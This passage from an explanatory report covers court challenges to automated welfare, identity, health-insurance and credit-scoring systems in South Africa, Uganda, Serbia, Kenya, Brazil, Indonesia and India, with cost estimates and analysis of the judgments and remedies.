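In March 2025 Twala let the government appeal to the Supreme Court of Appeal. The claimants wanted him to limit the appeal to some of the orders, but he refused because splitting the case would delay it (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so all of the orders have been on hold since.

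In its appeal papers, the Treasury defended counting every deposit as income. It argued that someone who gets a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next should qualify only in the second month, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. That makes sense for a grant meant to cover a single month's emergency, but less so if the R1,000 is a loan that must be repaid. The claimants called it "perverse" to treat money as income when people give it because the recipient cannot cope, allAfrica reported.

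The department cited complaints about the grant on X, the social network, as proof that applicants could get online, but the complaints prove this only for the people who posted them.

At the hearing on 25 August 2026 the judges pressed the state hardest on online applications. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Judge Pieter Meyer asked why offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when the online system began. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, cited self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach. Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices.

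Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, warned of "administrative paralysis" if staff had to process 15 million people by hand. The warning is a serious objection to abolishing automated checks but a weak argument against the order on applications, which keeps the website and adds a service counter for the minority who cannot apply online.

The Global Center on AI Governance joined the appeal as a friend of the court. Its representative, Letlhogonolo Mokgoroane, argued that when a machine refuses someone money for survival, that person is owed "individualised, intelligible reasons". Van Eeden said that applicants already learn why they failed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because software can easily produce a message such as "your account received R650 in May and the limit is R624". But a clear reason would not have helped the mother in the earlier example unless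 she could also show the tribunal that R400 of the money was for her child. Applicants therefore need the right to submit new evidence as well as reasons, and the government had already conceded in the High Court that its appeal process was too narrow. According to Gaertner, the centre is concerned about automation without safeguards and does not oppose automation itself.

The judges reserved their decision and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026.

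### Should judges decide what the state can afford?

The Treasury's main objection is that the High Court in effect wrote part of the budget. South Africa was due to spend R321.6 billion more than it raised in 2024/25, and grants of all kinds already cost about R250 billion a year. Any extra money for the SRD grant must come from clinics, schools or taxes, or from borrowing that later taxpayers repay. Voters can remove a parliament that makes this choice badly, but not a judge who does.

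The Treasury's cost estimates, as GroundUp reported them, are easier to judge when converted into the monthly amount each person would receive.

| Scenario | Cost a year | Implied grant per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, March 2025 | R35.2 billion | R370, for about 7.9 million people |
| 16.8 million people at the "current value" | R70.6 billion | R350 |
| 18 million people, raised for inflation | R93.5 billion | R433 |
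| Highest estimate | R139 billion | R644, if 18 million people received it |

The second row seems to use the grant's old value of R350. The last row assumes a much larger grant and many more recipients, but Twala did not order R644 or any other amount. Roberts reported the upper estimate as R109 billion. Brickhill told the judges that the claimants wanted small increases closer to inflation, and that the most recent increase, of R20 a month, had cost about R2 billion a year. That figure leaves out the cost of paying everyone who qualifies, which is by far the larger expense.

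The claimants answer that the case is about unlawful refusals, since the government itself chose the R624 limit and then turned away people below it. Brickhill said that "budget and affordability can never justify arbitrary exclusions" and that the government should change the criteria openly if it cannot afford so many recipients.

This answer is convincing for the orders on office applications, out-of-date databases, new evidence and unpaid grants. Those orders make the state follow its own rules. If the government finds the rules too expensive, it can amend them, but it would then have to defend the change in public. In 2022 it cut the income limit to R350, Black Sash sued, and within months the government had raised the limit to R624.

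The definition of income is a closer question. Judges routinely interpret words in regulations, but the Treasury told the High Court that excluding loans and gifts from income could raise the grant's cost to R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would pay for about 13.5 million people, some five million more than now. (The judgment also describes the R60 billion as an increase, which would mean more recipients than the 18.3 million people thought to be eligible.) The estimate helps both sides because it indicates how much the ruling could cost and how many people the Treasury expects the broad definition to keep off the grant.

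The objection is strongest against the orders on the R370 and R624 figures. Twala wrote that he was no expert in budgeting and left the new amounts to the minister, but he declared both figures unconstitutional and ordered a plan to increase them "without delay". He had some precedent in *Khosa* (2004), where the Constitutional Court extended grants to permanent residents despite the expense. But even the highest estimate in that case added less than 2% to the cost of grants, while raising the SRD bill from R35.2 billion to R93.5 billion would add about 23%. In *Mazibuko* (2009), which Twala quoted on the state's duty to explain its policies, the Constitutional Court upheld Johannesburg's free water policy and refused to fix an amount. An appeal court could follow that case and require the Treasury to justify the freeze without declaring the figures invalid, while keeping the orders against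 wrongful refusals.

The Treasury's fallback request is also reasonable. If it loses, it wants the court to suspend any declaration of invalidity for at least 12 months so that the checks do not end immediately.

### What people have received in the meantime

The orders have so far brought people no benefit. In June 2026 the grant was still R370 and the limit still R624, while the food poverty line had risen to R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). About eight million people receive the grant, roughly as many as in March 2023. The appeal has already taken 22 months, almost as long as the 24 months that the government asked for and Twala refused.

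Two changes happened while the case was pending, but it is unclear whether the lawsuit caused either. The R20 increase came in April 2024, after the department had filed its defence, and the government never explained the increase to the court. SASSA may have introduced its kiosks partly because of the complaints about online applications, but no court order required them.

Meanwhile, the Treasury has pushed SASSA to apply the same kinds of checks to the older grants, making the agency's 2025/26 operating budget conditional on bank, database and identity checks for children's, disability and old-age grants. In May 2025 SASSA put 210,000 beneficiaries under review for suspected hidden income, based partly on credit bureau data. According to the Universal Basic Income Coalition, SASSA's spokesman said there was "zero chance" that the agency was wrong, and added that people who could not disprove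 the allegation might face the police and a debt.

The coalition projects that the checks could wrongly exclude up to 45.7% of child grant recipients. That figure is probably much too high, because the projection applies error rates from a grant with a R624 limit to one whose limit for a single caregiver was about R5,600 in 2025. A R250 gift would rarely put a caregiver over the higher limit. But the databases have the same faults, and the High Court's orders cover only the SRD regulations. Even if the appeal fails, a pensioner whose grant stops because of an old payroll record would need a new case or a government willing to apply the ruling more widely.

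The appeal has also delayed a permanent replacement for the grant. The department says its Basic Income Support policy is ready for Cabinet, but the Treasury, which is one of the parties appealing, "insisted" on waiting for the judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Cabinet had already sent back an earlier draft in November 2024, and the Treasury also doubts that the country can afford the policy. Instead of replacing the SRD grant, the government has extended it until March 2028.

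## 2022 to 2026: eligibility systems in Uganda, Serbia and Kenya

In Uganda, old people miss out on a state grant because their identity card gives the wrong age or because they have no card. The grant, part of a programme called Social Assistance Grants for Empowerment (SAGE), pays 25,000 shillings a month (about seven US dollars) to people aged 80 or over. NIRA, the national registration authority, issues the card from a central register of fingerprints and photographs. The Registration of Persons Act of 2015 requires public services to ask for the card or its number, and health centres have asked patients for it since 2019.

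### Uganda: who is left without a card

Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues (2021) studied what this requirement did to women and older people living in poverty in *Chased Away and Left to Die*. They worked for CHRGJ, the New York University centre, and two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER) and Unwanted Witness. Between November 2020 and May 2021 they spoke to at least 459 people: 263 women and older people who had had serious trouble getting health care or the grant, 162 health workers and administrators, and 34 local officials. They also watched officials pay out the grant. Since all 263 had run into problems, the interviews show how exclusion happens but not how common it is.

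In Kayunga district, a young woman whom the researchers call Rebecca arrived at a health centre pregnant and bleeding. Staff told her they would not treat her without a card. Okye, a blind man of 88 in eastern Uganda, could not prove his date of birth when he registered because, like most Ugandans, he never had a birth certificate. Officials recorded him as nine years younger, which put him just below the minimum age for the grant.

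The researchers estimated how many adults had no card by comparing official counts of issued cards with projections of the adult population. The state auditor counted 12.7 million cards in 2019 for 18.9 million adults, so 33% had none. The interior minister's figures for March 2020, 15.23 million cards for 19.7 million adults, put the share at 23%. The researchers thought the gap might be growing, because NIRA had reported 14.6 million cards in October 2018, which implies only 19% had none. That comparison is unreliable because the auditor's later count was lower than NIRA's, so the two were evidently counting different things. There is better evidence of a problem in the official total, which rose by only about 40,000 between March 2020 and May 2021 while more Ugandans turned 18. The pandemic may partly explain the slow increase.

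The evidence is firmer for old people. Local governments had checked how many in their areas had no card or a wrong one, and senior sources told the researchers that the first results came to at least 50,000. The statistics bureau expected about 197,700 Ugandans to be over 80 that year, so roughly one in four had no card or a wrong one. According to Nile Post's *Gov’t dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022), the government said in February 2022 that 54,559 older people would miss the grant because they had no national ID.

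In 2021, correcting a card cost at least 50,000 shillings, or two months of the grant. ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda’s Digital National Identification System* (September 2026) put the charge for some errors at up to 200,000 shillings, or eight months of the grant. If the correction also needs a deed poll and a notice in the official gazette, the total is nearly a million shillings, or more than three years of the grant. A person in Okye's position has to pay this before receiving the first payment.

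The researchers trace the strictness to the system's origin as a security project. General Aronda Nyakairima, who took charge of it as interior minister in 2013, described it as a way to "monitor and know where people are". Some interviewees understood the reason for the requirement, including a nurse near the border who said that health workers wanted to keep medicine for Ugandans, a real concern for a clinic with few drugs. But the requirement also turned away many Ugandans, and the researchers concluded that it excluded far more people than was necessary for its security aims.

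### A suit that left the register alone

Earlier, in March 2021, the Ugandan government had announced that people would need the national ID to get a Covid-19 vaccine. ISER and Unwanted Witness sued, and the government soon reversed the policy, according to *‘Chased Away and Left to Die’*, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's press release for the study.

On 25 April 2022 they went to the High Court in Kampala again, with the Health Equity and Policy Initiative, to challenge rules that were already in daily use. They wanted the government to accept other forms of identification for the grant and for public health care, according to their press statement from Unwanted Witness. They did not ask the court to close the register or delete anyone's fingerprints. They challenged Sections 65(1)(j) and 66 of the 2015 Act, which make the register the primary source of data for these services,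 according to Daily Monitor's *CSOs petition court to nullify IDs for elderly*.

The claimants relied mainly on the rights to health, social security and equality. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* calls this novel, because earlier cases against identity systems had focused mainly on privacy, and exclusion had never been enough to invalidate one. The claimants also wanted the court to supervise the identity system after the ruling. They had more evidence of harm than most earlier litigants, and Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* records that the organisation added an expert affidavit on exclusion in other countries.

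Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs* reports the government's defence. Stephen Kasaija, who runs SAGE, swore that without a credible way to check identity and age, ineligible people would take money from those entitled to it. He cited a World Bank report on the need for reliable identification in such programmes. NIRA's director, Rosemary Kisembo, said it had 117 offices across the country. The argument about age deserves weight. Because the grant starts at 80, younger people have a reason to overstate their age, and a village elder who vouches for them may be a relative. Any alternative document would need some protection against false claims about age.

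Kasaija also swore that there was "no evidence" that using the register excluded older people from the grant, although the government had announced its figure of 54,559 two months before the claimants sued. In October 2026 he told members of parliament that SAGE had received 43,000 complaints from eligible people whose cards gave a different age. allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026) reports that he gave the example of a woman recorded as 70 whose son was 80. Nobody has checked all 43,000 complaints, and some may come from people who are too young. But an official comparing the mother's record with the son's would immediately see that one of them was wrong.

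Three digital rights organisations, CIPESA, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, asked to join the case as friends of the court, and the state objected that they were hostile to it. Justice Boniface Wamala of the High Court of Uganda admitted them in March 2023 (*Miscellaneous Application No. 650 of 2022*). He reasoned that a submission can favour one side without being biased, just as a judge's decision can. Philip Alston, a former UN expert on extreme poverty, also filed a brief. The main ruling came more than two years later.

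### What is known of the Ugandan ruling

Wamala ruled against the claimants on 10 June 2025, according to *The Ghost in the Machine*, a post on GlobalSouth.AI. The post says he held that Ndaga Muntu, as Ugandans call the national ID, is not a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. This account may be unreliable, because the post's case number differs from the one in the court's 2023 ruling. An opinion piece by a law student in The Observer says Wamala ordered no reforms, although he accepted that "misfeasance" by the agencies (doing a lawful job wrongly) had kept eligible people from the grant.

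If Wamala did reason this way about the word "digital", the claimants' own study supports him on the facts. Health workers copied card numbers into paper booklets, and many remote areas lacked scanners or the electricity to run them. But the argument does little to answer the claim, because staff would have sent Rebecca away for lack of a card whether they checked cards by computer or by eye, and the Act requires the card in both cases.

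The finding of misfeasance is easier to defend as a reason for leaving the Act in place, because a judge can hold that a law is valid and that officials apply it badly. But the judge would then usually order those officials to correct specific failures, for example by setting a date by which NIRA must review, free of charge, the ages of people over 70. Such an order would have left every working card in use.

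It is unclear whether the claimants appealed. In its September 2026 statement, ISER mentions neither the judgment nor an appeal, and again asks the government to accept other identification.

The requirement therefore remains, while the state tries to get cards to more people. A mass campaign that began in May 2025 had registered about 6.4 million of a planned 17.2 million new people, and renewed or updated 14.3 million records. ISER praised the effort but counted 10 million people still unregistered. Officials told parliament that 5.4 million printed cards lay uncollected, according to The Independent Uganda's *NIRA staffing crisis leaves millions of IDs gathering dust* (2026). Only 201 NIRA staff serve the public directly.

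Lowering the grant's eligibility age could help more than the lawsuit did. In November 2025, Nile Post's *Govt Lowers SAGE Eligibility Age to 65* reported a reduction to 65. If that took effect, Kasaija's woman of "70" would qualify without correcting anything, though she would still need a card. But in October 2026 members of parliament were still asking the government to lower the age from 80, so the change had apparently not reached the people it was meant for.

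### Serbia's Social Card

Serbia's system allows a different kind of mistake, because it keeps checking people who already receive help. The Social Card register began operating in March 2022 under a 2021 law. It gathers data about welfare applicants, recipients and people connected to them from other state databases, including records of income, property and family. When a new record conflicts with what the welfare office holds, the software alerts the local centre for social work. A social worker then decides whether to reduce or stop the payments.

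The law leaves the decision to a person, as it did in Telangana, but the alerts determine which cases social workers open. Like South Africa's bank check, the databases record amounts more readily than the reasons for them. The government argues that the register saves people from collecting certificates at several offices and identifies people who no longer qualify, which an overworked social worker might take months to notice.

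In 2022 the A11 Initiative, a human rights organisation in Belgrade, asked Serbia's Constitutional Court to review the Social Card law. It argued that the law lets the state process more personal data than it needs and endangers the right to social protection. Anyone in Serbia may make such a request, but the court decides whether to open a case. The register set up under the law was already in use when A11 applied. When Amnesty International published a study of the register in December 2023, it was still running and the court had not ruled. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

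### How Kenya prices health insurance

Kenya's Social Health Insurance Fund (SHIF) replaced an older scheme on 1 October 2024. A salaried worker pays 2.75% of gross pay, which the employer deducts. Most Kenyans have no salary, so the state uses a proxy means test to estimate their household income from a questionnaire and charges 2.75% of the estimate. The minimum is 300 shillings a month.

Suppose a family that sells vegetables earns 12,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 30,000 because the family lives in a brick house that a grandfather built. It should pay 330 shillings but is billed 825, nearly 7% of its income. In Telangana, a family lost a benefit when the software overestimated its wealth. In Kenya the same error raises the family's bill, and a family that can't pay goes without cover even though it is registered. If the formula underestimates a family's income, the family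 loses nothing and the fund loses a little money.

Even with a perfect formula, the minimum of 300 shillings would be more than 2.75% of income for any household with less than about 10,900 shillings a month. A family with 5,000 shillings pays 6%, and only a change in the rules could fix that.

Gitonga (2026) reports in *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* that petitioners and civil society groups told the court that people without salaries carried a disproportionate burden. Press accounts of the judgment give no figure for how many households the formula had placed too high. Estimating that number would require measuring what a sample of households earn and spend and comparing the results with the formula's estimates. Without that figure, neither side can say whether the vegetable sellers are a rare or typical case.

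### The March 2026 judgment

Senator Okiya Omtatah and two activists, Eliud Matindi and Magare Gikenyi, sued in September 2024 to stop the launch. They argued that the state had not put in place the regulations the scheme needed. They also challenged the contract for its computer system, which the ministry had awarded without ordinary competition to a consortium that included Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company. The launch went ahead, and Justice Bahati Mwamuye of the High Court ruled in March 2026.

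He rejected most of the legal challenge. He held that the statute and the regulations were valid, and that the ministry could buy the system itself because the agency that should have done so was not yet working. On the contract, allAfrica's *Court Upholds Safaricom-Led Health-Tech Contract Terming Procurement Gaps Insufficient* reports that he found weak documentation and too little openness. He said the special procedure was "not a license for opacity", but nobody had proved fraud, and he thought judges were poorly equipped to second-guess technical evaluations. Kenyan judges had taken a similar view of the design of Huduma Namba in 2020.

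The petitioners won on the harm to patients. The government had launched on a fixed date, before enough people had registered and before the software worked. Hospitals could not process claims, so some insured patients paid cash, and others went without dialysis or cancer treatment. Mwamuye said the failure was "not a mere administrative inconvenience" and found that it violated the rights to health and dignity in Articles 43 and 28 of the constitution.

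He nevertheless left both the fund and the contract in force. More than 18.7 million people had enrolled by early 2025, and he wrote that cancelling the scheme "would risk precipitating a profound disruption in the health sector". He made a structural interdict instead, with these terms:

- Nobody may be refused emergency or life-saving treatment.
- The means test for people without salaries must be fair.
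- Patients must have a clear, public way to complain and get an answer.
- The state must be more open about how it bought the computer system and how it runs it.
- The health ministry, the authority that runs the fund and the Treasury must file a plan within 90 days, then report every three months for a year.

The order about emergencies is the easiest to enforce, because a relative, a doctor or a reporter can tell the court when a hospital turns a patient away. The order about the means test is much harder to enforce because, according to press reports, the ruling did not define a fair test. The ministry could add two questions to the form and call the result fair, and the vegetable sellers would have no standard for challenging that claim. An order to publish what share of households the formula overcharges, and by how much, would have given them one.

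The plan was due in mid-June 2026 and the first quarterly report around September. It is unclear whether the government filed either. Capital FM's explainer *What the High Court ruling on SHIF and IHITS means for Kenyans* named the 90-day deadline as the first thing to watch. The petitioners are the most likely to return to court if the ministry misses it.

### Enrolment as a reason to leave a system running

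Mwamuye's reason for keeping SHIF is strong. A woman who needs dialysis twice a week needs someone to pay the hospital, and the older insurance scheme no longer existed to do so. Cancelling the fund to protect patients' right to health would have harmed patients first. The majority in India's 2018 Aadhaar case reasoned similarly. Governments also deserve some credit for a scheme that works for most of its users.

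But enrolment is a reason only against cancelling, not for making an overcharged household keep paying while the ministry writes its plan. Mwamuye could have capped contributions at the minimum for any household that disputed its estimate until someone had checked it. No patient would have lost a hospital bed, though the fund would have lost some income, perhaps a great deal if many households disputed their bills, and the Treasury could fairly have complained about that.

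The Ugandan case is the clearest example because the claimants asked for so little. They wanted clinics, for instance, to accept a voter card or a letter from a local council, which would take nothing from the millions of people who hold a national ID. The state had a decent argument about fraud but hardly any about disruption. Yet the claimants got less than the Kenyan petitioners, who had asked the court to strike down the whole scheme. The Ugandan claimants had also requested the kind of court supervision that Mwamuye later ordered in Nairobi.

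The difference may lie partly in the law. The Kenyan constitution contains an express right to health that judges enforce, whereas the Ugandan claimants' supporters relied partly on human rights treaties. The judges may also have seen the fault differently. In Kenya the state chose a date and patients missed treatment in the following weeks, so the judge could connect the harm to one decision. Uganda's exclusions built up over years because of forgotten birth dates, fees and distant offices. A judge can more easily treat these as poor administration than as a violation by the state, though the people excluded go without the grant either way.

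The government also controls how many people are enrolled. Omtatah sued before the launch, when nobody depended on the new fund. By the time Mwamuye ruled, the launch he called unreasonable had produced the enrolment that saved the scheme. A ministry that expects to be sued can conclude that it should launch early. A court could prevent this with an interim order, but such orders have drawbacks, as the 2024 fight over Kenya's identity cards showed.

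Kenya's enrolment total of 18.7 million, fewer than half of Kenyans, leaves out the people these cases are about, and it doesn't show how many of those enrolled could afford the contribution. In Uganda, 10 million people were not on the register. Judges who weigh the interests of the enrolled could also ask the state to estimate how many people the system has excluded or priced out before deciding how much of it to leave in place.

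Mwamuye's supervision is due to end around the middle of 2027. The quarterly reports, if they arrive, could supply that number for Kenya, but only if the ministry compares its estimates with what families actually earn. The orders, as the press reported them, do not require that comparison.

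## 2014 to 2026: credit scores and loan apps

There is little strategic litigation over credit algorithms, partly because people turned down by a bank or loan app usually have no public body to sue. By contrast, a Kenyan family whose income is overestimated by the health insurance formula can sue the ministry that adopted it. Brazilian courts have decided whether companies may score people without their consent and what a credit bureau may reveal about them. The main cases in Indonesia, India and Kenya concerned loan charges, data taken from phones and the harassment of debtors, not how apps decide who gets a loan.

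### A score is not a database

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for federal law apart from the constitution, ruled on credit scoring on 12 November 2014. It used a procedure for questions that recur in many appeals, in which the judges decide a representative case and lower courts apply the answer to the rest. The ruling is known as Tema 710, and in October 2015 the court condensed it into the single sentence of the STJ's *Súmula 550* (2015). Besides defining credit scoring, the judges reached four conclusions, which a later panel repeated in the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 2115461* (2024):

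1. Credit scoring is lawful under a 2011 law on credit records.
2. Companies that use it must respect privacy and be as transparent as possible.
3. They do not need the consumer's consent, but a consumer who asks must learn where the data came from and which personal information counted.
4. Abuse makes the scoring company, the database manager, the source of the data and the lender jointly liable for non-financial harm, even if they were not at fault. Abuse means using excessive or sensitive information, or refusing credit because of data that the consumer can show were wrong or out of date.

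The companies won on the main point. At the time, a bureau needed a person's signed consent to open a file on their payment history, according to *O caso do sistema “credit scoring”* (2015), an article in a Brazilian law journal. The judges held that this rule did not apply to scoring because a score is a method and not a database.

Consumers gained rights over the data that go into a credit score but not over the formula, so they can learn which characteristics *x* the lender considered but not the weights *b* (in the notation used earlier). Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 20%. A woman has repaid an old debt, but the bureau still lists it, which raises her *z* from −2 to −1 and her estimated probability from 12% to 27%. She can find out that the debt counted. To prove that the debt caused the refusal, she would also need its weight and the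 lender's cut-off, and the 2014 ruling entitles her to neither.

A refusal based on accurate data is even harder to challenge. The 2011 law treats information as excessive if it has no link to credit risk, so a lender could defend using someone's neighbourhood by showing that people there default more often. The law bans data on health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and beliefs, but a neighbourhood can be a proxy for some of these. A score could also be used to pick out people likely to accept a ruinous loan. *Analysis of credit scoring systems of fintechs* (Teixeira, 2021) found that Brazilian rules did not address this danger.

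### Selling the data behind the score

Aira Freitas sued Serasa, a Brazilian credit bureau, for selling her personal details through services such as "Lista Online" and "Prospecção de Clientes" (customer prospecting). The organisations that looked her up included an association for older people. She argued that her telephone number, address and star sign were useless for judging whether to lend to her. The lower courts rejected her claim, partly because they thought the service resembled credit scoring, which does not require consent.

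On 8 October 2024 Justice Nancy Andrighi and her colleagues on the STJ's Third Panel reversed that result. If a score is not a database, she reasoned, then the exemption for scores does not cover the database behind them. The argument that had protected scoring companies in 2014 thus helped a consumer ten years later. Under the ruling, a bureau may give a lender three kinds of information on different terms:

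| Information | What the bureau needs |
|---|---|
| Credit score | No consent |
| Credit history | The person's specific authorisation |
| Contact details and payment records | The person's express consent, unless the recipient is another credit database |

The panel ordered Serasa to stop giving out Freitas's details and to pay her 11,000 reais, about 2,000 US dollars. She did not have to prove that she had suffered harm.

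The judges also applied Brazil's data protection law, in force since September 2020. Maranhão and Campos, comparing it with European law, point out that it is unusual in accepting the protection of credit as a reason to process personal data without consent. Andrighi accepted this reason for opening a file, provided that the bureau tells the person, but not for selling contact details. The Supremo Tribunal Federal had already protected such details in ADI 6387.

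The STJ's panels disagree about damages. In August 2025 the Third Panel again presumed harm when a bureau shared ordinary personal data. In November the Fourth Panel found such sharing unlawful but refused compensation without proof of harm, according to the STJ (2025). The difference largely determines whether people will sue, since few can prove that a stranger's access to their phone number harmed them. The court has chosen two appeals to settle the question as Tema 1404, which was still pending on 6 April 2026, according to the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado da Bahia's *Recursos Repetitivos (STJ)* (2026). A win for consumers would restrict the sale of contact details, but credit scoring would still not require consent.

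Challenges to scoring formulas are lacking even though people are willing to sue. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 24,000 Brazilian decisions on the data protection law from one year and analysed 5,555 of them. The sale of data by credit bureaus was a leading topic in all five editions of the survey. In the disputes over automated decisions that the report highlights, drivers blocked by ride apps rely on a statutory right to review.

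### Indonesia: suing the state for failing to supervise

In 2021, citizens in Indonesia brought a citizen lawsuit over online loans with LBH Jakarta, a legal aid organisation. In this type of lawsuit, people sue the state for neglecting a duty to the public. The defendants included OJK, the financial regulator. According to OJK (2024), the claimants wanted the regulator to issue rules and strengthen its supervision so that the law would protect everyone who used a loan app.

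Two lower courts refused to hear the case because it concerned government action, which belongs in the administrative courts. The Supreme Court overturned their rulings in 2024. Administrative courts review specific decisions about specific people, but these claimants complained of a general failure, so the civil courts could hear them. The judges then granted the claim. Dwipawestri (2025) concludes in a thesis on the case that they held the government's neglect in supervising online lending to be an unlawful act under the civil code. The ruling is useful to claimants elsewhere because it treats a regulator's inaction as grounds for a citizen to sue.

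On paper, the state did much of what the claimants had asked. OJK said on 25 July 2024 that it respected the ruling. It issued a new regulation on online lending that year and a circular in 2025. The Supreme Court (Mahkamah Agung) adopted a procedure for cases that OJK brings on behalf of consumers. OJK had held the power to sue since 2011, but there were no rules for how courts should handle such cases (Mahkamah Agung, 2025).

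It is harder to say how much of this the lawsuit caused. OJK insisted that it had already been tightening its rules, and it issued a consumer protection regulation in 2023, before the ruling. The court also faulted supervision, which new rules improve only if officials enforce them.

### India: a petition overtaken by the central bank

Dharanidhar Karimojji, a freelance digital marketer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in the public interest against instant-loan apps. He wanted a cap on interest, an end to harassment by debt collectors and a complaints body in every state. Chief Justice Sharma (2023) sets out one of his examples in *Dharanidhar Karimojji vs Union Of India & Anr*. An app offered 17,000 rupees for seven days, deducted 5,015 rupees in fees and tax upfront, and demanded 18,190 rupees back. The charges for the week were nearly 52% of the 11,985 rupees the borrower received. Karimojji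 put them at 36.5%, which is their share of the full 17,000 rupees.

On 15 January 2021 the judges asked the government and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to respond. The RBI had set up a working group on digital lending two days earlier, a timing that the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Digital lending in India* calls a coincidence. The judges then had the bank report on its progress, and in August 2022 it announced binding rules for the lenders it regulates and the apps that work for them:

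- Loans and repayments must pass directly between the borrower's bank account and the lender's.
- The lender must state the full annual cost before the borrower signs.
- Borrowers may leave the loan during a cooling-off period without a penalty.
- Apps may collect only the data they need, with explicit consent that the borrower can withdraw.

In January 2023 the judges closed the case, saying no further orders were necessary, and told the RBI and the government to ensure strict compliance. The petition probably kept some pressure on the RBI, but the working group was set up before the court's first order, so the lawsuit was not the only cause of the rules.

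Karimojji did not get the interest cap he sought. The rules also do not cover lenders that operate outside any law, a group the RBI itself identified. The judges left the government to decide what to do about them. The working group had recommended that lenders document the features their algorithms use, but the main points of the rules, as reproduced in the judgment, do not mention scoring.

In another public interest case, Himakshi Bhargav alleges that loan apps extract users' personal data in breach of the RBI's 2025 guidelines. In early 2026 the Delhi High Court said her petition raised "a serious concern". The court told the RBI to explain what it had done to enforce its rules, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court seeks RBI’s response on PIL alleging data breach*.

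### Kenya: a regulator with small fines

Kenya's data commissioner, rather than a court, has led the action against loan apps. Her office received nearly 150 complaints about WhitePath, a lender whose apps allegedly read users' phone contacts and sent those contacts unwanted messages. In April 2023 it fined WhitePath and another company, Regus, 5 million shillings each, according to Techweez (2023). WhitePath had not obeyed an enforcement notice, and Regus had not answered the regulator's letters.

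The Data Protection Act caps the fine the commissioner can impose on a company at 5 million shillings (roughly 40,000 US dollars) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of 10 billion shillings therefore risks no larger a fine than one with 500 million, and may treat the fine as a cost of collecting debts.

In March 2025 the regulator fined WhitePath again, this time 250,000 shillings. The company had listed a man as a guarantor without his consent and pursued him when the borrower defaulted, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (2025). The smaller fine is understandable because the case concerned one person, but the first fine had evidently not ended the company's misuse of data.

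Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the loan apps KeCredit and FairKash, 2.975 million shillings in September 2023 after complaints that the apps sent harassing messages to users' contacts. The company petitioned the High Court, arguing that the regulator had ignored its improvements and applied secret standards. In *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), Justice E. C. Mwita dismissed the petition because the company should have used the ordinary appeal that the Act provides. A similar rule had kept Yash Pal Ghai out of the Huduma Namba case in 2021. In Mulla Pride's case the rule protected the regulator, and the judge did not decide whether the fine was fair.

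A month earlier, the regulator lost a case over its order that a lender pay Maina Kimaru 700,000 shillings for incessant promotional messages. The High Court found the regulator's process fundamentally flawed, according to MZIZI Africa's *Premier Credit Limited v Maina Kimaru* (2025). For a person with a small grievance, complaining to a regulator is cheaper and quicker than going to court, and in Kenya the complaint can be oral. But if the regulator's procedures are careless, the lender can get the decision overturned in court.

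Complaints have continued. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's determination in *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026) concerns a man who said a lender had contacted him about a loan that had nothing to do with him.

### Why the formula stays out of court

A refused borrower usually has no evidence beyond the refusal, whereas someone whose contacts get threatening messages can use the messages on those contacts' phones. According to Joelsons's *O credit scoring à luz da LGPD*, companies that develop scores say they cannot disclose their formulas without giving away business secrets. Colombia's Constitutional Court made a state agency justify such secrecy under a transparency law, but that law's duty to publish applied to the state. A private lender can usually keep its code secret unless a judge orders disclosure.

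The money at stake is also small. Few people would hire a lawyer over a refused loan of 5,000 rupees, and the loss is hard to prove when another app may lend the same sum an hour later. Combining many such claims in one case would require finding the borrowers, most of whom do not know that they were scored wrongly.

Contract law favours the lender too. A borrower normally accepts terms that let the app use personal data, and a lender may choose its customers. South Africans who were refused the R370 grant could argue that the state owed them the money under its own rules, but few people have a legal right to a loan. Claimants who want a wider remedy therefore sue the regulator, as in Indonesia and India. Such a case depends on what the regulator failed to prohibit, and it is much easier to write a rule against abusive debt collection than against an unfair weight in a formula.

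Lenders also have a serious argument for leaving scores alone. Colaço and Sampaio argue in *Right to Informational Self-Determination in the Credit Market* that shared credit records lower the cost of lending and make credit easier to get, though they also warn about the loss of control over personal data. Suppose half of all applicants default 5% of the time and the other half 35%. A lender that cannot tell them apart faces 20% defaults and must charge 25% interest to break even, ignoring other costs. With an accurate score, it could charge the safer half about 5%, and many people who could not afford 25% would be able to borrow. The riskier half would have to pay about 54% or would be refused loans.

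The Indian case contains some evidence that people want quick loans. The RBI told the judges that digital lenders provide loans within minutes, and Karimojji's own petition cited a press report that one platform had lent 12 billion rupees in a financial year. This evidence does not show that scoring brought in borrowers whom banks had wrongly refused, and more loans do not prove a benefit if many cost 52% a week.

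A lender could test its formula by making small loans to a random sample of the people the formula rejects and counting how many repay. If most did, the formula would be shutting out good borrowers. A regulator could require this test without seeing the code, and the results would give refused borrowers evidence they cannot collect themselves.

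## 2022 to 2026: global technology companies and frontier AI

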